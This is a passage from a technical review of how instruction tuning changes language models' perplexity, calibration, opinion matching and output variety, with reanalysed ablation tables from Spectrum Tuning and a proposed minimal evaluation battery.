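In most matched pairs, tuning worsened perplexity on human text, prediction of people's choices, match to opinion as measured by token probabilities, and loss on examples from a new source, and it reduced variety. Kang and colleagues cite similar agreement among their own diagnostics, except for the Qwen2.5 models on dialogue acts. Tuned models do better on yield when the prompt contains only a description, and many do better on SimBench, where Hu and colleagues let them write percentages.

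This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the measures may all be detecting the same change. A model that only became overconfident would do worse on perplexity, calibration, opinion match and variety.

Measures can also agree that tuning did harm while disagreeing about where it did most. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base models with their tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. They recorded the probability of each answer, then sampled five explanations for the answer the model preferred. In all nine comparisons, tuning raised the calibration error of the token probabilities and made the five explanations more alike. But on a school science test, Mistral 7B had the largest loss of variety and one of the smallest increases in calibration error. Ranking the nine comparisons by each change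 gives a correlation of only 0.10. (The paper doesn't report this figure, but it follows from its tables.)

### Rankings of tuned models

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B appear in both Kang and colleagues' study and *Spectrum Tuning*, so a small comparison of the measures is possible. Tuning multiplied Llama's perplexity on Reddit replies by 1.8 and Qwen's by 6.5. The tuned Llama also had lower calibration error on all five tasks and matched all seven opinion datasets more closely. Given only a description, it produced about 24 distinct valid outputs per 100 samples, while Qwen produced 5 or 6. Qwen did better on MAUVE, scoring 0.78 against Llama's 0.69. Llama may do well on the other measures partly because Meta tuned it more lightly, which would also help explain why it is a much weaker assistant, scoring 24.6 on AlpacaEval 2 against Qwen's 63.1.

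Larger comparisons exist for a few pairs of measures. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) tests how closely a model's samples follow a target distribution. Across models, its score correlates at −0.21 with the number of distinct answers on *NoveltyBench*. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers but ranked near the bottom for following the distribution. Closely related measures agree more, as on SimBench, where total variation distance (TVD) and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) have a correlation of 0.92 across models.

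Mixing models from before and after tuning can make two measures look more closely related than they are among tuned models. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six assistants on answers to the World Values Survey. They measured how closely each simulated answer matched that of a real person with the same profile, and how much the answers differed between people from different countries. Across the models before and after one round of fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.96, because fine-tuning improved accuracy and reduced the differences between countries. Among the twelve fine-tuned models, it was −0.47 and not statistically significant, though with so few models a real relationship could easily go undetected.

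Combining published results is difficult because benchmarks cover different models. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) correlates several creativity and diversity benchmarks, but has to leave gaps in its table and estimate one benchmark's averages from binned data. None of these studies compares how models rank by perplexity on documents with how they rank by response to author, date or genre.

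### Eleven versions of one experiment

An ablation table in *Spectrum Tuning* is the best available test of whether the measures rank models alike. It has scores for eleven configurations, including the base and instruction-tuned models, on learning from examples, opinion matching and yield. Each figure is an average over Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Loss and accuracy are for multiple-choice tasks with examples, and both are relative to the default method.

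| Configuration | Loss | Accuracy | JSD from target | Yield, description only | Yield, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Base model | 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.083 | 5.8 | 37.2 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 2.62 | 0.98 | 0.228 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Trained on the first output only | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.067 | 37.9 | 33.0 |
| Trained on the last output only | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.103 | 17.1 | 35.4 |
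| Trained on every token | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.075 | 33.0 | 40.6 |
| Trained on 3,900 knowledge and reasoning sequences | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.111 | 12.7 | 21.2 |
| Trained on 3,900 of the usual sequences | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.086 | 21.8 | 35.5 |
| Format tokens start as a bracket | 1.43 | 1.03 | 0.063 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| Format tokens start at random | 1.44 | 0.87 | 0.079 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Started from the instruction-tuned model | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.069 | 33.4 | 42.0 |

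*Spectrum Tuning* doesn't report how these columns correlate. The next table gives rank correlations between them, with the eleven rows ranked from best to worst in each column. A value of 1 means two measures give the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| | Accuracy | Opinion match | Yield, description only | Yield, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
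| Accuracy | | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Opinion match | | | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Yield, description only | | | | 0.45 |

These correlations are rough. Even if the eleven rows were independent, a value below about 0.62 could easily be chance, and only one of the ten exceeds that. The rows aren't independent, since nine of them are variants of one training method applied to the same three model families. Leaving out the instruction-tuned model changes the correlation between loss and opinion match from 0.14 to −0.15, but the correlation between opinion match and description-only yield only drops from 0.80 to 0.78.

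The strongest agreement (0.80) is between opinion match and yield without examples, both of which use prompts that contain no examples. Yield without examples agrees less with yield from three examples (0.45). In this experiment, the kind of prompt seems to affect a ranking more than whether the researcher is measuring opinions or variety.

Two of the rows show how this happens. A model trained only on the last output of each sequence always has examples to predict from during training. Its loss and accuracy with examples stay within 2% of the default, but its divergence from the target rises from 0.069 to 0.103, and its description-only yield falls by more than half. A model trained only on the first output has just the description to predict from. It slightly beats the default on opinion match and description-only yield, but its yield with examples drops from 42.1 to 33.0. A researcher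 who measured only loss with examples would have found all three versions about equally good.

The bracket row shows a different conflict. Spectrum Tuning uses two or three special tokens to mark where descriptions, inputs and outputs begin and end. By default, their initial embeddings come from the instruction-tuned model. Initialising them from the base model's embedding of a bracket gave the best opinion match and the best accuracy of all eleven versions, but also the third-worst loss, 43% above the default. One likely explanation is that this version puts more probability on tokens that aren't valid answers. That raises the loss, but the opinion score rescales the probabilities of valid answers to add up to one, and accuracy depends only on the most likely response. Both yields were also lower, as expected if the model gives more invalid outputs.

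In a separate experiment, the researchers reduced the batch size from 2,048 to 256 so that the model received more updates on the same data. Accuracy rose by 7%, description-only yield rose from 36.7 to 45.9 and divergence fell to 0.063, but loss rose by 9%. Ranking the four batch sizes they tried by loss gave exactly the opposite order to ranking them by accuracy. Most of the extra loss seems to come from one task, political statements. At a batch size of 512, Gemma's loss on that task was 3.53 instead of 2.47, while its losses on the other four multiple-choice tasks hardly changed.

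### Erased or hidden

The last row of the ablation table suggests that instruction tuning probably hides most of the ability to predict people rather than erasing it. Spectrum Tuning lowered the instruction-tuned models' divergence from 0.228 to 0.069, the same score it achieved from the base models, and raised their description-only yield from 11.7 to 33.4. Such brief training seems unlikely to have taught the models this much about unfamiliar populations.

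Some of the recovery may still be new learning, since the training data included 3,000 sequences of individual answers to OpinionQA and thousands of simulated random draws. Recovery was less complete on free text, where the loss stayed 5% above the default. In Li and colleagues' experiment, tuned models remained worse than base models at predicting ordinary text even after further training on it. The hidden-ability account therefore has better support for short answers than for long documents.

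### Disagreements within one kind of test

Measures that are supposed to test the same thing can also conflict. Karouzos and colleagues found that tuning made Olmo 3's stories more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. A model may describe a distribution accurately but fail to sample from it. Its default output can stay collapsed even after recognition training has made it steerable again. Tuning can improve a model's predictions where people agree while worsening them where people are divided.

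Whether measures of wording and meaning conflict depends partly on which texts a researcher compares. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes one study that compared outputs across different prompts and found that tuning raised lexical diversity and lowered semantic diversity. Another study compared outputs for the same prompt and found that preference tuning lowered both. The measures can also diverge as responses become more novel. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), embedding distance kept rising up to the top novelty rating of 5 from a judging model, but counts of word sequences were already near their maximum at 2 or 3, so such counts can't separate moderately novel responses from very novel ones.

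Questionnaires and tasks can give conflicting results for the same simulated people. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave four recent assistants profiles that specified a personality, an enjoyment of effortful thinking and a level of "cognitive reflection", the tendency to check one's first intuition. The assistants then answered the same questions as 473 adults. One question was how much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. The correct answer is none, but many people say 27 cubic feet.

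The simulated populations had a JSD from people of 0.10 to 0.24 on the personality and thinking questionnaires, and 0.34 to 0.74 on the reflection tests. Every person simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks on the reflection tests, including those whose profiles described them as rarely reflecting. The other three models made some intuitive errors, but on a newly written test 49% to 82% of their simulated people got everything right, compared with 8% of real people. The ranking of the models also depended on the task. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human rate of intuitive errors, while Gemini 3.5 Flash came slightly closer to people's written explanations of everyday decisions. The study didn't include base models, so we can't tell from it how much of this comes from tuning.

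### Why the scores diverge

Two models can change rank depending on the measure. Suppose people split 60/40 between two answers. A base model gives the answers probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, and puts the other half of its probability on outputs that aren't answers. A tuned model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

The tuned model has the lower average log loss, 1.23 against 1.37. But when the probabilities are rescaled to cover only valid answers, the base model matches people exactly, while the tuned model has a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.35. Both models are 60% accurate because both favour the majority answer. Ten samples from the base model contain an average of 1.9 distinct valid answers, compared with 1.4 from the tuned model. If the tuned model then writes "60% and 40%", it scores the same as the base model on opinion match.

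Compliance with the format, calibration and knowledge each affect some scores and not others:

| Score | Probability on non-answers | Overconfidence | Knowledge of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss or perplexity | Worsens it | Worsens it | Improves it |
| Accuracy of the top answer | Usually no effect | No effect | Improves it |
| Distance after rescaling | No effect | Usually worsens it | Improves it |
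| Yield | Worsens it | Worsens it | Little effect |
| Embedding distance between samples | Often raises it | Lowers it | Little effect |
| Distance of written percentages | Little effect | Partly hidden | Improves it |

Post-training improves compliance with the format and usually worsens calibration. A measure that mostly reflects compliance therefore favours the tuned model, while one that mostly reflects calibration favours the base model. The readout affects which result the researcher sees.

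The measures also differ in how much they depend on knowledge. SimBench scores correlate strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, but only at 0.48 with scores on a mathematics competition test. *EvoLM* (2025) finds almost no correlation between the validation perplexity of post-trained models and their accuracy on reasoning tasks. A tuned model could therefore score highest on SimBench because it knows more, even if its probabilities have moved further from human text.

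Accuracy has a further problem when each person has answered only once. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, point out that when the recorded answer happens to be an unusual one, a model certain of that answer scores higher on accuracy than a model with exactly the right probabilities. Log loss can also rank the two models wrongly on a single answer, but not on average over many contexts. The size of an improvement also depends on which distance between distributions is used. Compared with ordinary SFT, Wang and colleagues' training method reduced KL divergence by 78% but TVD by only 31%.

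### A minimal battery

These causes suggest a small set of controls that would make results from different studies comparable.

1. **A matched base model.** Comparing a tuned model with its own base model holds the pre-training data and the size constant. The numerical precision should match too. Hu and colleagues ran their 70-billion-parameter base models with weights compressed to 4 bits but reached the tuned models through commercial interfaces.
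2. **The best prompt and readout for each model, plus one readout shared by both.** The best settings prevent an unfamiliar format from looking like lost ability. The shared readout shows whether the model's own probabilities changed or whether it merely does well when it writes percentages. Researchers should choose the settings on separate data.
3. **Human text and answers newer than the training data.** Otherwise a model can score well by remembering published results, as the best model in Bang and colleagues' study probably did on the General Social Survey.
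4. **A shuffled-context control.** A model can predict people well without using what the context says about them. When Binz and colleagues added participants' age, nationality, education and other details to the prompt, predictions changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations, for base and tuned models alike. The base models' lead on that dataset therefore doesn't come from using such details better.
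5. **A refitted temperature.** Fitting it separately for the base and tuned models removes uniform overconfidence from the comparison. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives a reason to expect this to matter. It scored the four OLMo 2 7B checkpoints on opinion surveys using written percentages. Without recalibration, post-training improved the match on the World Values Survey and worsened it on two other datasets. On those two, recalibration helped the post-trained checkpoints much more than the base model.
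6. **Scores by level of human disagreement.** An average over all questions can hide a gain on consensus questions and a loss on contested ones. Wang and colleagues derive a lower limit on the error of any model that always gives the same answer. With five options and a normalised entropy of 0.9, its TVD from people is at least 0.54, however well it chooses the answer.

The shuffled-context control matters most for conditionability, because the other five mainly remove alternative explanations. Suppose a tuned model has twice its base model's perplexity, but refitting the temperature removes most of the gap. If replacing a shuffled context with the true one improves its predictions as much as it improves the base model's, the tuned model has become overconfident but is still conditionable. If the improvement is much smaller than the base model's, the tuned model has stopped using part of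 the context, even if its answers match the population as a whole.

Running the battery on many matched pairs would also show whether the measures rank tuned models similarly. With 30 independent pairs, a rank correlation of about 0.36 would be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.62 for 11 pairs. The pairs would need to come from developers with different tuning recipes, because 30 variants of one recipe would have the same weakness as the ablation table.
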